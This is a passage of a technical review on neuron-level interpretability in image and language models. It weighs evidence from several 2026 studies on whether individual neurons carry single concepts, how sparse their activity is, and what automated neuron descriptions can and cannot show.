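Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer could be interpreted. In one circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network was not storing the feature there. He also retrained the model with architectural improvements but the same size and training data,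 and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not mix unrelated things.

He explains most remaining oddities as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron repeatedly expands to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron mixed unrelated meanings.

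Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2–4%. In 2023, OpenAI's first automated study of neurons, which he started, found only about 1.7% of them interpretable. He warns that the 90% figure depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

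The image experiments seriously challenge the old examples, but they do not rule out superposition, since the tiny network did fit five features into two dimensions. Even if neurons were readable, the problem would remain elsewhere in a language model. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Lenses, probes and most SAEs read that stream, so interference would still affect them.

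#### Goodfire's tests

Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic evidence in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

For each token, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the experts (small MLPs) that the token passes through and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

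Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with the language model's predictions of them repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions also let the agents write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

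The 73% figure is the most impressive because it comes from testing whether a description is good enough to replace the neuron. The 95% figure is weaker evidence because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a vague description of a Colorado neuron would pass. A harder test would use passages about neighbouring states.

Random baselines matter here too, because Korznikov and colleagues found good descriptions for some latents with random encoders. Tigges and colleagues appropriately include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes, but none of their headline figures is a margin over such a baseline. Those figures alone therefore cannot show that neurons are better units than other directions.

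#### Is the activity really sparse?

The sparsity result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In every family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, the share of neurons fell as the models grew, but the number rose:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
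|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons is 21.5% of the total, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. Google DeepMind trained its SAEs for the same family to have 10 to 150 active latents per token. This suggests that a full explanation in terms of neurons would be very long, although the comparison is inexact because the SAEs may raise the loss by a different amount. It is still consistent with 200 neurons being enough for verb agreement, because predicting whatever word comes next uses far more of the model than choosing between "is" and "are".

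inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left one expert untouched, the shared one that every token passes through. Once the shared expert counts, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. With all the neurons ranked together, it needs 12%.

The neurons may also look selective partly because of the router, which sends tokens to experts. If a router sent only sports text to one expert, every neuron there would seem to be about sport. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect may be smaller there.

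#### Which texts describe a neuron

A neuron's description depends on the texts researchers use to write it. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that safety researchers most need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations. The post lists kinds of text that Goodfire should test, including jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary web text might fail on these. Descriptions of SAE latents have the same weakness, and using neurons instead does not remove it.

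Examining a neuron's output can help explain why it activates on seemingly unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on prompts about both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Its automated description does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

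They read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, so this evidence for studying neurons directly still relies on a post-hoc tool and has the same limits, such as missing directions that encode an operation instead of a word.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. As steering vectors, neurons work about as well as trained methods. This makes them useful when there are no labelled examples, but an organisation that has labelled examples would usually do better with a probe for detection.

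### What researchers still have to do

Each approach removes part of the problem. Steerling-8B gives exact contributions at its last layer, sparse models have circuits that people can check completely, and neurons need no choice of dictionary width, sparsity or seed. The three costs do not disappear, however:

| Approach | How an explanation can still be wrong | Choices that remain | Work for each new model |
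|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | A label omits part of what its concept carries | Concept library, annotating model | Train with the module, then retest the labels |
| Few connections | People misinterpret a unit in the circuit | Tasks, degree of sparsity, method of finding circuits | Train a sparse model, then find and name its circuits |
| Native neurons | A description fails on unfamiliar text | Texts, cut-off for weak activity, what counts as one job | Describe the neurons again and repeat the interventions |

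Automation, such as Goodfire's agents, can reduce the work of describing neurons, but someone still has to check that the descriptions hold on the texts that matter. Like SAEs and probes, these methods also need to be calibrated on models with known hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap have begun to do this for neurons, using fine-tuned models with planted behaviours.

An auditor who has to investigate an existing model cannot retrain it. Most deployed language models have neither a concept module nor sparse weights, so of the three approaches only the study of neurons applies to them directly. Studying neurons still requires access to the model's internals, and as testingthewaters notes, nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether results from open models carry over to those companies' secret architectures.
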